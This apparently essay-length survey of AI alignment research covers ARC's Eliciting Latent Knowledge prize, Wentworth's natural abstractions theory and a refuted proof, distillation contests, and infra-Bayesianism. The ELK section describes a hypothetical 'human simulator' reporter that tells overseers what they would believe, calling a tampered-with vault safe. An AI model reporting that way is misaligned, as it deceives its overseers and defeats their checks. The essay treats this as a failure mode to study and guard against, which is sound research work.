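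The research then proceeds as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a situation in which it might fail. The builder explains what an honest reporter would do in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce. The builder can argue that the situation makes no sense. If that fails, the builder needs a new method.

The obvious first method is to train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it stays honest on hard ones. The breaker answers that training could produce a "human simulator", a reporter that predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. On easy cases it gives the same correct answers as an honest reporter, so training doesn't separate the two. But when a plan tampers with the camera so that the diamond only appears safe, the human simulator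 will report that it is safe.

The builder next proposes having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 will see nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gives a wrong answer in training, so the method defeats the earlier counterexample.

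The breaker then proposes a better simulator, which reasons as well as it can with human concepts, checks for every flaw a person could think of, and spots number 9. It passes the training but fails once the AI finds an attack that relies on physics no human understands. Better labels make it harder for a bad reporter to pass the training, but one still can.

The breaker doesn't have to show that any of this is likely, because Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case. The breaker must still argue that the AI understands the question, knows the right answer and gives one that is unambiguously wrong. Either player can leave details vague until the other asks for them, just as mathematicians write informal proofs they expect to be able to formalize.

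### Paying people to play

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes to outsiders who took the role of builder and proposed solutions to its ELK problem. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded a total of $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. A proposal earned a prize if ARC thought it overcame every counterexample listed so far, so even the winning proposals had not solved the problem.

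Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous, by penalizing it when its answers change sharply but the situation barely does. A thief might hide the theft behind a screen showing a film of the diamond. The thief takes one second to put up the screen on the first attempt and half as long on each later attempt, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two camera frames. The vault hardly changes between the ninth and tenth attempts, so an honest reporter gives nearly the same answers both times. The human simulator reports a theft on the first nine attempts and then reports on the tenth that the diamond is safe.

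ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes a sentence but can reverse its meaning, so an honest reporter would also have to make sudden jumps and would be wrongly penalized for them.

ARC grouped about 90% of the submissions into families by the counterexamples that defeat them. Someone with a new proposal can look up its family and see which counterexamples it has to overcome. Most submissions explored approaches ARC had already considered, but several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it.

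The format still required judgement. ARC had to decide, for example, whether a counterexample counted as old if it had the same structure as an earlier one but different details. It admitted to making many "fuzzy judgment calls" and to using slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It also warned that the lack of a prize wasn't a consistent signal of a proposal's value.

### Does the problem matter?

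A proposal that fails the game might still work on every AI anyone builds. ARC acknowledged in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that the situations it worried about "may or may not come up in practice". And a proposal that survives could still fail on a counterexample that nobody has thought of.

Most of the 2021 report is about one subproblem, matching up the different concepts that an AI and a human use to describe the world. Even a complete solution to it would have been hard to value, because Christiano and colleagues couldn't tell whether it was 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of the whole problem. They had explained the subproblem clearly enough for people to submit hundreds of proposals, but that didn't help them settle its size.

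ARC hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or a clear sense of why the problem was hard. It has since moved to a different agenda. A physicist who visited in late 2025 wrote in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that the original problem had made philosophical sense but was hard to translate into experiments. By then ARC was working on what it calls the matching sampling principle, the idea that researchers should be able to predict a model's behaviour from its internal workings at least as well as they could by running it on many inputs.

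The visitor gives an example of why this might help. Nobody can run enough tests to show that a model fails less than once in 10³⁰ uses. But if a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability below 10⁻¹⁰, its probability is below 10⁻³⁰.

This agenda has produced measurable results. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple neural network with random weights more efficiently than sampling does. ARC has also started a contest to improve such algorithms, in which accuracy should be much easier to judge than it was in 2022.

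The part of the agenda closest to the diamond problem has gone less well. Researchers want to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, as when a camera shows a diamond because someone tampered with it. Winer reports that this work is mostly on hold and that nobody has turned the goal into a well-defined conjecture. Until someone does, a breaker can't do much with it.

Christiano returned to run ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he calls its plan a "specific and falsifiable technical bet". He thinks that if the plan fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete.

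The value of that success depends partly on whether existing safety methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Christiano puts the chance at 20–30%. One commenter doubted that any real safety methods existed beyond rewarding models for good behaviour. ARC can test its estimates by running a network and counting, but it has no comparable way to test Christiano's 20–30%.

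## What did a full distillation of one agenda reveal?

Soares tested one of Wentworth's claims with a simple example involving two traders and an alien. Testing a whole agenda takes much longer, because its claims depend on one another and the author may have spread them over years of posts. In 2023 three researchers attempted this for natural abstractions, Wentworth's main agenda. He answered their criticisms in public, and one of the three later reviewed the effort. In 2025 two other readers found a serious error in a newer part of the theory.

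### Summaries that any mind would use

In this agenda, an abstraction is a summary of a system that drops most of the detail and keeps what is useful for predicting the system's behaviour. Nobody could follow every electron in a computer chip, but an engineer can predict the chip's behaviour almost as well by tracking the voltages at various points. A programmer can ignore the voltages too and treat the chip as a logical circuit.

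The page *Natural Abstraction* (2022) on the forum LessWrong reproduces Wentworth's hypothesis. He claims that the information about a system that matters far away is usually much smaller than the system, and that many kinds of minds will learn approximately the same summaries of the system.

Soares, who had developed much the same hope at MIRI years earlier, explains it with a box of gas. Suppose someone wants to predict the velocity of one particular particle a long time from now. A being that knew the starting state precisely enough and could simulate every collision would get it right. Everyone else can do no better than a standard spread of velocities that depends on the average energy of the gas. A superintelligence that can't do the full simulation has no advantage over a physics student, so it will need the concept of energy or something equivalent. Soares's "wild hope" is that trees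 and windows are a bit like energy in this respect.

If the hypothesis is true, alignment becomes easier because an AI would have its own versions of many human concepts, and people could look for them inside it. In an especially lucky case, those concepts would include human values. If the hypothesis is false, researchers may have to work harder to make AI systems use human concepts.

### Nine claims and two theorems

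By 2023, a newcomer had to piece the theory together from many posts, most of which stated their mathematics informally. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) assembled it in *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*. They met with Wentworth to check their understanding and showed him a draft. Jenner did most of the writing, and Chan and Lang each worked out a formal proof of one theorem.

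The distillation showed that people were treating two hypotheses as one. The first is that different minds converge on similar abstractions. The second is about the mathematical form of those abstractions, which Wentworth thinks consist of redundant information, meaning information that can be recovered from many separate parts of a system. For example, someone could work out how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of it, but not the velocity of a single atom on the far side. A reader could easily accept the first hypothesis and reject the second.

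They then divided the two hypotheses and their background assumption into nine claims. Six of these show roughly how uneven the support was.

| Claim | Support by 2023 |
|---|---|
| The world allows good short summaries | Many everyday examples |
| Most minds draw on the same small pool of summaries | No theorem; mixed evidence from neural networks |
| The pool is roughly discrete | No theorem |
| A general-purpose mind can learn any summary in the pool | No theorem; people learn "snow" from very few examples |
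| Natural abstractions depend only on redundant information | Informal proof sketches |
| Most information is not redundant | Intuition and examples; no theorem |

Wentworth's usual summary of the hypothesis left out discreteness, but the hypothesis depends on it. A mind could track a gear's speed and its temperature, or only some blend of them, such as speed squared times temperature. If every blend were equally useful, there would be a continuous range of possible concepts, and two minds would have no reason to choose the same ones.

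The Telephone theorem takes its name from the party game in which people whisper a message down a line. Each person hears only the person before, so the line can lose information about the original message but can't gain any. If *X*₀ is the original and *Xₜ* is what person *t* hears, the information *I*(*X*₀; *Xₜ*) never rises as *t* grows and can't fall below zero, so it must level off. People far enough along would therefore draw nearly the same conclusions about the original message as their neighbours.

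Suppose the message has two yes-or-no parts. Everyone repeats one part perfectly, but each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping the other. The tenth person will have the unreliable part right 99% of the time, and the thousandth person about 57% of the time. As the chain gets longer, this approaches 50%, no better than a coin toss, so in the limit only the perfectly repeated part survives. Wentworth's idea is that abstractions are the information that survives in this way as it spreads through the world.

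The other theorem generalizes an old result in statistics by Koopman, Pitman and Darmois. A statistician who knows that heights follow a bell curve can estimate its centre and width from just the sum of a million measurements and the sum of their squares, because the individual measurements add no further information. The bell curve belongs to a class of distributions called exponential families, and the old result is roughly that only this class allows a complete summary that stays short however much data comes in. Wentworth extended it to systems in which each variable interacts with a few neighbours. If a short summary captures everything such a system reveals about its underlying parameters, all but a few of the variables must follow an exponential family.

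Wentworth hoped to use this to show that natural abstractions have an equally convenient form, and his 2022 research plan mentioned a proof. Chan, Lang and Jenner report that he had since found the proof was wrong and gave an 80% chance that the statement itself was false.

### The gaps

The post's list of gaps is probably its most useful part for anyone trying to judge the agenda. One gap is that the theorems describe infinite limits, whereas people use abstractions at finite distances. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away, but noise makes it undetectable from another galaxy. In the telephone example, the unreliable part counts as lost under the theorem, although the tenth person could use it with hardly any risk.

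Soares had run into the same problem with Wentworth's later definition of redundancy. Under that definition, redundant information is whatever survives when someone repeatedly picks a variable at random from a collection, forgets its value and draws a new one based on all the others, forever. Soares tried to apply this to windows, since anyone who forgot a window's width could make a good guess from other windows. But he found that the theorem about this process works only with infinitely many variables, and he objected that there are only finitely many windows.

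A simple case shows the difficulty. If a collection of variables is finite and every combination of values has at least a small probability, a run of unlikely draws will eventually turn any combination into any other. Redrawing forever therefore erases everything, including the information that looked redundant. Soares pointed out that physicists often ignore mathematicians who complain about what happens to an equation at infinity, because the equation works well in finite cases. Wentworth was claiming the same freedom from rigour for a theorem that worked only at infinity. He told Chan, Lang and Jenner that he totally agreed about infinite limits and had been working on the problem for months.

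He disagreed about the choice of variables. Suppose two particles are either both near position +1 or both near −1. Either particle's position then shows which side they are on, so that information is redundant. But a physicist could equally describe the pair by their centre of mass and the distance between them. Only the centre of mass shows which side they are on, so the redundancy disappears. Wentworth replied that physics provides a preferred way to divide up the world, because things mostly affect what is near them, so it makes no sense to use variables that mix distant places. One author answered that the centre of mass of many particles also mixes distant places, and physicists use it all the time.

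A physicist who works on quantum mechanics supported Wentworth in the comments. The same problem comes up in the physicist's field, where researchers look for quantities that many separate parts of the world record, and several of them also use location to choose the variables. The physicist had found the post because someone noticed the similarity and passed it on. The authors had complained that Wentworth engaged too little with existing work, and their explanation attracted a specialist who knew some of the related work.

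Encoding looks like the most serious gap for alignment. The theorems are all about how much information something contains and ignore how that information is encoded. Cryptographers can easily scramble a file in a way that is practically impossible to reverse, so that it still contains all the original information but nobody can read it. Two minds might therefore have the same abstractions by Wentworth's definitions while neither could make sense of the other's. The hope of finding human concepts inside an AI depends on people being able to recognize them. Wentworth also agreed with this, and said it was the main thing he had worked on over the past month.

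Some of the central claims also had no theorem behind them. The Telephone theorem does not prove the claim about small summaries, although Wentworth had written that the claim was "now basically proven" by it. The theorem still holds if everyone in the line repeats the whole message perfectly, and in that case the surviving summary is as long as the message. Wentworth conceded that he had been "a bit overexcited". He had assumed from his experience of physics that whatever survives would be small.

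Soares found a similar hole in the work on exponential families. The theorem there assumes that a short summary exists, but he wanted to know why short summaries exist so often. Wentworth agreed that this was "a great big gap" and admitted that he kept forgetting to distinguish the summary from the parameters it was meant to summarize.

There were also few experiments, although Wentworth had started the theory to make experiments possible. In April, September and December of 2021, he had seemed optimistic about running them soon. By March 2023 he had tried a few small ones without writing them up. An attempt to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, a simulated world of cells on a grid, basically failed, while one on an image-generating network worked quite well. The distillation suggested another experiment, in which a program would look for the smallest summary of a handwritten digit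 that makes the pixels independent of one another. If the theory is right, the summary should capture roughly which digit it is and the style of the handwriting. The distillation acknowledged that this experiment also had serious problems.

### Was it too early to be precise?

Wentworth accepted most of these gaps but not the accompanying advice to state claims and proofs more precisely. He thinks researchers should add formality only when they have found the right formality. He already expected to replace the infinite versions of his theorems, so polishing them would have been wasted effort. In his view, academics often formalize their work to make it defensible, even when the formalism doesn't match reality well, whereas he was trying to find the right answers quickly. Where he didn't trust the formalism, he saw little point in making it easy for others to find mistakes in it.

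The authors' main argument for precision is that it divides the work more fairly. A critic can refute a precise claim with a single counterexample but has to refute every version of a vague one. In the comments, one author agreed with Wentworth about academia and admitted to having put things in papers only to make them defensible. But they thought the best level of precision for finding the truth was higher than Wentworth's.

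The same author hadn't realized from the posts that Wentworth considered his results provisional. Most of his writing suggested that a large part of the theory was finished, and he had once described its core as 80% "nailed down". This lack of clarity is a stronger objection than the general case for rigour. A labelled sketch does readers little harm, but readers who mistake a sketch for a proof may build on it. Wentworth replied that the author's instincts were perhaps better than his own, since finite cases had turned out to be harder than he expected.

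One commenter on Soares's review did not feel misled, having asked Wentworth about his progress every month or two and heard each time that he had nothing robust yet. People who talked to Wentworth could therefore have a more accurate picture than people who only read his writing. But conversation was a time-consuming substitute for clear writing. Soares once questioned Wentworth throughout a trip that airline problems extended to about 36 hours, and still couldn't identify what was bothering him about the mathematics.

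Another defence of informality is that other people can add the rigour. Wentworth wrote in one post that he would ignore some subtleties, "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later". The Telephone theorem and its companion had been public for about a year and a half before Chan, Lang and Jenner fully formalized them for the first time. They concluded that researchers shouldn't count on others to add the rigour unless someone makes sure it happens.

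### A good explanation of a fading topic

Vanessa Kosoy, who leads a group working on a mathematical theory of learning for alignment, called the post a great review and added a weakness missing from it. If all minds learn the same abstractions, researchers need to study which abstractions a mind can learn, and how much data and computation it would need. Another reader returned to the post "again and again" to explain the hypothesis to others.

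One author later reviewed the post and was proud of the breakdown into claims and stood by the criticisms, but now doubted that the post had been particularly useful. It was partly meant for junior researchers who were too optimistic about the agenda, and fewer of them seemed to be interested by then. Wentworth was writing less about it and no longer taught in a training programme that had introduced newcomers to his ideas, and other kinds of safety research had become popular. The author also said that people might have quietly become more pessimistic. The post may have influenced their judgement in this way, but nobody measured this.

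The author mainly regretted the post's emphasis. It explained many specific gaps without making the overall difference clear: the two sides hardly seemed to disagree in the comments, yet Wentworth's writing remained "wildly more optimistic" than the author's own view. A reader deciding whether to join the agenda could have finished the very long post without learning how promising the authors thought it was. The author still thought such distillations could be worth the effort, but would now concentrate on a few key points.

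### From infinite limits to dice

Wentworth and David Lorell later built a version of the theory that works in finite cases. Its central object is the *natural latent*, which *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* illustrates with a biased die. Suppose someone rolls the die 2,000 times. Anyone who already knows the bias learns almost nothing more about the second 1,000 rolls from the first 1,000. Either half is enough to estimate the bias fairly well. Any other variable that meets these two conditions must carry approximately the same information about the rolls as the bias does.

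In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell use this idea to ask when two agents that make the same predictions but have different internal models can translate each other's concepts. 2,000 rolls are enough, so the complaint about infinite limits no longer applies. But someone still has to choose how to divide the rolls into two parts, and a scrambled version of the bias would meet the conditions just as well as the bias itself. The gaps about variables and encoding therefore remain, at least in the basic definition.

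In April 2025 the two offered money in *$500 Bounty Problem* for a proof that whenever a natural latent exists, there is also one that an observer can work out almost exactly. A reader later illustrated the difference between *stochastic* and *deterministic* natural latents with a mirror that fogs up at some temperatures and skin that gets goose pimples at roughly the same ones. The temperature is a natural latent because it explains why the fog and goose pimples go together, and each reveals about as much about it as both do. But neither reveals the exact temperature, so it is only a stochastic natural latent. They do reveal whether the temperature is in the range that fogs mirrors, so that simpler fact is a deterministic one.

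Nobody claimed the bounty. In August 2025, after spending most of four months on the problem, Wentworth and Lorell published their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". They expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on this theorem.

### The step that failed

The proof relied on a smaller theorem from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which they had published just before. In the mirror example, suppose someone looks at the mirror and picks a random temperature from those that usually go with a mirror in that state, so the new temperature depends only on the mirror. According to the theorem, goose pimples would still be nearly as good a guide to the new temperature as the mirror is, with an error at most nine times as large as the errors at the start.

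Wentworth and Lorell measured these errors by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much worse predictions get when they use one set of probabilities and another is correct. KL divergence doesn't behave like an ordinary distance, which makes it awkward to work with, so they first reduced the problem to tiny errors. If someone usually replaces the latent with a blank and only occasionally keeps it, every error shrinks by the same factor, so a bound that holds for tiny errors must hold for all of them. For tiny errors, they thought, they could replace KL divergence with the square of an ordinary distance. Three steps of equal length cover at most three times the distance of one, so the squared distance would be at most nine times as large.

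The replacement works only if the ratio between the two sets of probabilities is close to 1, and shrinking both by the same factor doesn't change that ratio. Suppose an event has a probability of 1% in one set and 0.01% in the other. The KL divergence is about 0.036, but the approximation gives 0.016. If the event becomes a thousand times rarer in both sets, these figures fall to about 0.000036 and 0.000016. Both are tiny, but the approximation is still less than half the true value. It gets worse without limit as the ratio becomes more extreme.

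Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen reported the mistake in October 2025, in a comment on the theorem. They had a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold. With Lorell's help they soon found others in which it grew without limit, so no larger number could replace the nine. Within days, Wentworth and Lorell were more than 80% sure that the flaw was fatal to "a pretty big chunk of our theory".

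### Why somebody found it

Harwood and Gillen had set out to learn the proofs and improve the bound. They found the flaw after about 20 hours, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), and spent several more days making sure of it.

They had worked through the whole proof and, Gillen wrote, "felt confident of every step" before they began to doubt the theorem. Another commenter on the post called the shrinking trick "magic" and was suspicious of it, but found no problem in the rest. Careful reading was not enough to find the error because it was in how two steps fitted together, and each step looked fine alone.

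The precise statement helped more, because the theorem contained a definite number and a computer could search for cases that exceeded it. Harwood and Gillen ran this search only because they wanted evidence for a number smaller than nine. Such a search would have been much harder to run on the looser claims of 2022.

But Wentworth and Lorell had run a similar search, seen similar counterexamples, and dismissed them as rounding errors. Gillen at first assumed the same and spent a full day looking for the fault in the code. He and Harwood ruled out rounding error by recalculating the example with software that can work to any precision, and the violation was still there. Once they knew the theorem was false, the proof's clear layout helped them find the faulty step.

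Rare expertise seems to have mattered least. The two later wrote that someone more comfortable with this kind of mathematics might be able to repair the proof, which they had failed to do. In Open Philanthropy's 2016 review, by contrast, it took a specialist with exactly the right background to find the flaw in MIRI's lemma. This comparison favours Chan, Lang and Jenner in their argument with Wentworth about precision, since two patient readers found in a few weeks at most what the theorem's authors had missed. But the episode also gives Wentworth's side some support. One of the first things he and Lorell asked afterwards was whether KL divergence had been the right measure of error, so they may have spent months on a formalism they would later replace.

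### Repairs, and a proof without an explanation

Lorell published a repaired version of the smaller theorem on 31 October 2025. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of the two sets of probabilities with their average instead of with each other. No probability can be more than twice an average that includes it, so the extreme ratios that broke the first proof can't arise. The square root of this divergence is also a true distance, which makes the geometric argument valid. If the two initial errors are *a* and *b*, the new error is at most (2√*a* + √*b*)². When *a* and *b* are equal, this bound is nine times either error, the same factor as before.

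The larger theorem still needed a proof in terms of KL divergence. In January 2026 Harwood and Gillen gave numerical evidence that it was true. They ran tens of hours of automated searches on small cases, in which each variable could take only two or three values. The best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the error of the best stochastic one. They also described a strategy for a proof. Three simple latents are always available: a constant, a copy of one variable and a copy of the other. If one of these always had an error within a fixed multiple of the best possible, the theorem would follow.

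Harwood and Gillen had stated that strategy precisely enough for a reader to refute it in one comment with a short example. The reader considered two strings of random bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are independent. The shared half is a natural latent with no error, but each of the three simple latents has a large error.

Lorell proved the larger theorem in August 2026 with the help of language models, after about a month of experiments. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It shows that for any stochastic latent, there is a deterministic one with at most 1,771 times the total error. Other contributors, also using AI, soon reduced that factor to 698 and then to 96, and one extended the theorem to any number of variables. Another contributor had separately written a formal version of the conjecture before Lorell's proof appeared.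 The proof covers that version too, which is good evidence that the computer checked the statement people cared about.

Wentworth and Lorell now have a proof of their theorem, but still no readable account of why it is true. Lorell declined to write the proof out in prose, calling it unsuitable "for even impolite human company", and wants a simpler proof and a constant between about 2 and 5. One contributor thought a tighter bound would probably reveal more about the structure of the problem, but doubted that the theorem mattered much to the agenda compared with other work. Another commenter promised to spend as long as it takes to understand the proof once someone lowers the constant.

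## What did distiller roles, contests and overview posts achieve?

The three researchers who worked through natural abstractions in 2023 were doing the kind of work Wentworth had called for in *Call For Distillers* (2022). He wrote that many technical alignment researchers explain their ideas badly, and that even good writers need a long time to explain them well. He published one of his own posts about two months after he had the rough mathematics, because explaining it took a lot of work. He still didn't think the explanation was very good, and he hadn't yet written a good account of why the result was interesting.

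Wentworth described two jobs. An *independent distiller* chooses published research and explains it without working for the researcher. His example was Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about alignment, though for a wider audience than Wentworth had in mind. An *adjunct distiller* works with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up what they are thinking about and why. Mark Xu, who co-wrote "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", had done this for the researchers Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger.

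Both kinds of distiller explain what the research is for, find new examples and pick out the intuitive story behind an argument. An adjunct also saves the researcher time and may speed up the research by supplying an example the researcher lacked. Wentworth thought the scarcest skills were inventing examples while reading mathematics and extracting the central story from it. A distiller also has to do most of the interpretive labour so that the researcher and the readers don't have to.

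Wentworth's list doesn't include finding mistakes. One reader asked whether it should, and assumed that people would want distillers only once they had some confidence in the original claims. A distiller with the skills Wentworth wanted could hardly avoid testing the work, since Soares found the hidden assumption in the claim about markets by inventing a small example. But a distiller can easily write a clear summary of an argument without testing it, and beginners were probably more likely to do that.

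### Prizes, courses and a hackathon

LessWrong featured the essay and recommended distillation as a way for newcomers to start contributing. A chemistry student commenting on the EA Forum copy of *Call For Distillers* was eager to start but didn't know which research was worth distilling or what a great distillation looked like.

Less than three weeks after the essay appeared, the effective altruism group at the University of California, Berkeley, announced a distillation contest for students. The group offered $2,500 for the best entry, $1,250 for the runner-up and up to 15 smaller prizes, and listed articles that seemed to need explaining. It received 48 entries from students at 26 universities and awarded 17 prizes worth $9,000. The winner explained Wentworth's own work on *selection theorems*, which are about what kinds of agents evolution or training tends to produce.

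The contest had five judges, all of whom worked on alignment, and two of them scored each entry on qualities such as depth of understanding, clarity, length and originality. But the organizer measured the contest's success mainly by the people it found, such as students who joined the group or whom she could recommend for jobs. Wentworth's feedback suggested that the winner was at about the right level for SERI MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers. So the contest could probably identify talented people, but it is much less clear whether it helped anyone judge the research. The organizer, who hadn't studied computer science, and a couple of other readers found the entries helpful, but nobody seems to have checked whether researchers used them.

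SERI MATS included distillation in its programme. One result, from July 2022, was an explanation of Hubinger's *training stories*, a format for describing how a training method is meant to produce a safe model and the reasons to expect it to work.

A six-week course followed in September. According to *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* (2022), its organizers wanted three to five groups of three or four people. Participants would spend a week each on the value of distillation, technique and understanding difficult material, then write for two weeks and review how it went. If every group had filled and everyone had finished, the course would have produced 9 to 20 posts, but there doesn't seem to be a public count of the actual number. One applicant thought participants should write from the first week, because feedback on real writing would teach them most. The same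 applicant called distillation a "Plan B" in case a research engineering career didn't work out.

AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site connected with Rob Miles, ran distillation fellowships to improve its articles. It also held short writing events, including one advertised in *Join AISafety.info's Distillation Hackathon (Oct 6-9th)*. The planned prizes for one such event were $1,000, $600, $300 and $100 for the best four entries, plus $200 for another serious entry picked at random. One of the people running the site reported about 20,000 visitors a month, but most of them presumably wanted an introduction to AI safety rather than the help a specialist would need to judge a new theory.

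### Distillations without distillers

A later commenter on *Call For Distillers* thought some of the results of this wave of projects were great but many were "kinda meh", and now felt a slight aversion to any post with "distillation" in its title. Good distillation takes a lot of skill, and most of the people attempting it were beginners, who wrote distillations partly to teach themselves. The commenter thought this was a reasonable way to learn, but it made good distillations harder to find, so an effort to reduce research debt had added some of what Olah and Carter call noise.

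The commenter also pointed out that Wentworth had called for distillers, not distillations. A contest can get 48 students to write one explanation each without persuading any of them to spend years getting good at it. The commenter was giving only one reader's impression and wasn't sure how much of the wave the essay had caused, but the impression fits people's incentives. The EA Forum user grant notes that distillers and researchers need very similar skills, so most people who could become good distillers become researchers instead, for status or impact. Even Xu, Wentworth's example of an adjunct, fits this pattern, because Wentworth believed that Xu had taken on the work in order to do technical research later.

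The same EA Forum comment defends distillation by beginners on the grounds that a newcomer can write a good but not great distillation, and a senior researcher can check it for errors in much less time than it would take to write one. No announcement for the contest or the course promised that the original researcher would check the results.

Some readers of Wentworth's essay objected to treating distillation as separate from research. One argued that researchers also read things, get confused and work through their confusion, but may not bother to write down how. Someone who sets out to explain a paper may also find that it is wrong, which is original research. Another reader suspected that the distinction comes from thinking of alignment as mathematics, where a theorem can be badly written but is hard to dispute. But much conceptual work is a long argument spread over posts, talks and replies,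 and restating someone's position clearly is often part of that argument.

I think this objection is mostly right about the activity.

 

Chan, Lang and Jenner produced formal proofs while explaining someone else's theory, and Harwood and Gillen refuted a theorem they had set out to learn. Magdalena Wache, who combined distillation with a new formal treatment of causality in a 2024 research fellowship, has since co-written a paper on the subject with the researchers whose ideas it extends. But even if explaining is part of research, somebody still needs the time and money to do it.

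### Infra-Bayesianism, the hard case

Shortly before Wentworth's essay, Abram Demski, in *[Closed] Job Offering*, had advertised for someone to explain *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning and decision-making by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel. Demski thought the theory very promising, but several people had told him that they "bounced off" the existing posts. He had worked carefully through the first three and still couldn't apply the ideas with confidence. Applicants had to be good editors and fully understand the mathematics, including topology, functional analysis and measure theory, a combination of skills that few people have.

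The theory starts from a weakness of ordinary Bayesian agents, which spread their belief over a set of hypotheses and shift it as evidence comes in. The usual guarantees that such an agent will learn assume that one of its hypotheses is exactly true. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) gives an example where this assumption fails. An agent believes a coin has some fixed bias, so after *h* heads in *n* flips it puts the chance of another head at (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). But the flips come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After the four heads, the agent has seen five heads in seven flips and gives heads a probability of 2/3, but the next eight flips are all tails. The agent makes the same kind of mistake at the end of every run, however long it watches.

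The real world is far more complicated than any hypothesis an agent inside it could hold, so some failure of this sort looks unavoidable. As Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP (2021), "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity." An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can instead be a set of probability distributions. For example, it might predict every second flip and allow anything for the rest. The agent then chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result across the set.

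A betting game shows the difference. There are two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. A very good predictor called Omega chooses which one to ask. A correct bet wins $1.10, a wrong one loses $1, and players may refuse to bet. Bob, an ordinary Bayesian, assumes that his choice of answer has no effect on whether it is correct, and expects to gain

0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.05.

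But Omega knows how Bob would answer both questions and asks one that he would get wrong whenever it can. Bob is right about both only a quarter of the time, so he actually expects to gain

0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, considers a set of hypotheses about how Omega chooses instead of committing to one. In one of them, Omega always picks a question she would get wrong. Any bet therefore has a worst-case value below zero, so she refuses to play.

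### Can outsiders judge it now?

There are now many more ways to learn the theory. adamShimi (2021) published *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, a 28-minute explanation, before Demski's advertisement, and one commenter thought the AXRP interview was the first account they hadn't given up on. According to a reply under the advertisement, someone got the job and produced some work. In 2022 other people published a distillation and a series of videos for beginners, and Appel wrote exercises that let readers reinvent much of the theory. MIRI commissioned the sequence that contains the betting game, and the sequence's author finished it at CORAL, with comments from Kosoy.

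In 2023 a researcher offered $500 to anyone who could explain the theory in the language of game theory, and others added $980. The researcher suspected that much of the theory was a game between the agent and an imaginary opponent who chooses the worst case. No entry did exactly what the researcher had asked, but one won $1,110, 75% of the money, for explaining the main ideas without mathematics. Because it left out the mathematics, the entry could give readers an intuition for the theory but not a way to check it.

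These explanations have made it easier to judge what is new in the theory. A commenter on Demski's advertisement had opened four of the original posts and still had to guess that the central object was a way "to put some bayes in your bayes". Someone replied that it generalizes sets of probability distributions, which were already used in the field of imprecise probability. The theory also has a better rule for learning from evidence than updating every distribution in the set. An agent that did that might later want to abandon a plan it had made for exactly the evidence it then saw. In another reply, a proponent of the theory acknowledged that an equivalent rule had appeared in a 1993 paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler, and said that the main novelty was combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory. An outsider would have had trouble learning that from the original posts.

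One reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* made a more specific objection, doubting that an agent must be able to compute a hypothesis to learn that it is true. Suppose an unknown rule assigns a number to any network of points. The number is the size of either the largest group in which every point is connected to every other, or the largest group in which no two points are connected. Both are very hard to compute for large networks. But the learner can identify the rule with one question, by asking about a network of *n* points that are all connected, for which the first rule gives *n* and the second gives 1. Someone replied that the example was correct but that such cases were contrived, since nobody could write down a set of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe.

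Another dispute was about Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the player to leave a second, smaller prize behind. One version of infra-Bayesianism gives infinite reward to cases in which the predictor is wrong, so an agent that plans for the worst case ignores them. A critic asked why the theorists didn't just exclude those cases, since they seemed to be assuming the result they wanted. A defender replied that newer versions don't need the infinite reward, and that the real test is whether an agent can learn to do well when it faces such games repeatedly. Ordinary reinforcement learning can fail at this, while an infra-Bayesian agent provably succeeds under certain conditions. The critic found the point about learning valuable but decided that their philosophical approaches differed too much for further study to be worthwhile.

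The most thorough outside judgement of infra-Bayesianism came from the winner of the game theory contest, who had spent three and a half months on it at SERI MATS. The theory consisted mostly of definitions and conjectures, with very few proven advantages over older theories, but its many formulas had led the winner to presume that it already solved much of the problem it addressed. The winner still thought the theory was impressive progress for two people working on hard questions, but advised newcomers to try those questions themselves before studying it.

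The winner also doubted that a theory of ideal agents would help with real ones. The winner argued that a better mathematical account of rational choice wouldn't have helped British generals predict Napoleon, and that the first dangerous AI might be as far from the ideal as Napoleon was. Kosoy hopes that real systems will be close enough to the ideal for the theory to apply, or that people can build systems on principles they understand better, but explaining the mathematics can't settle whether either will happen.

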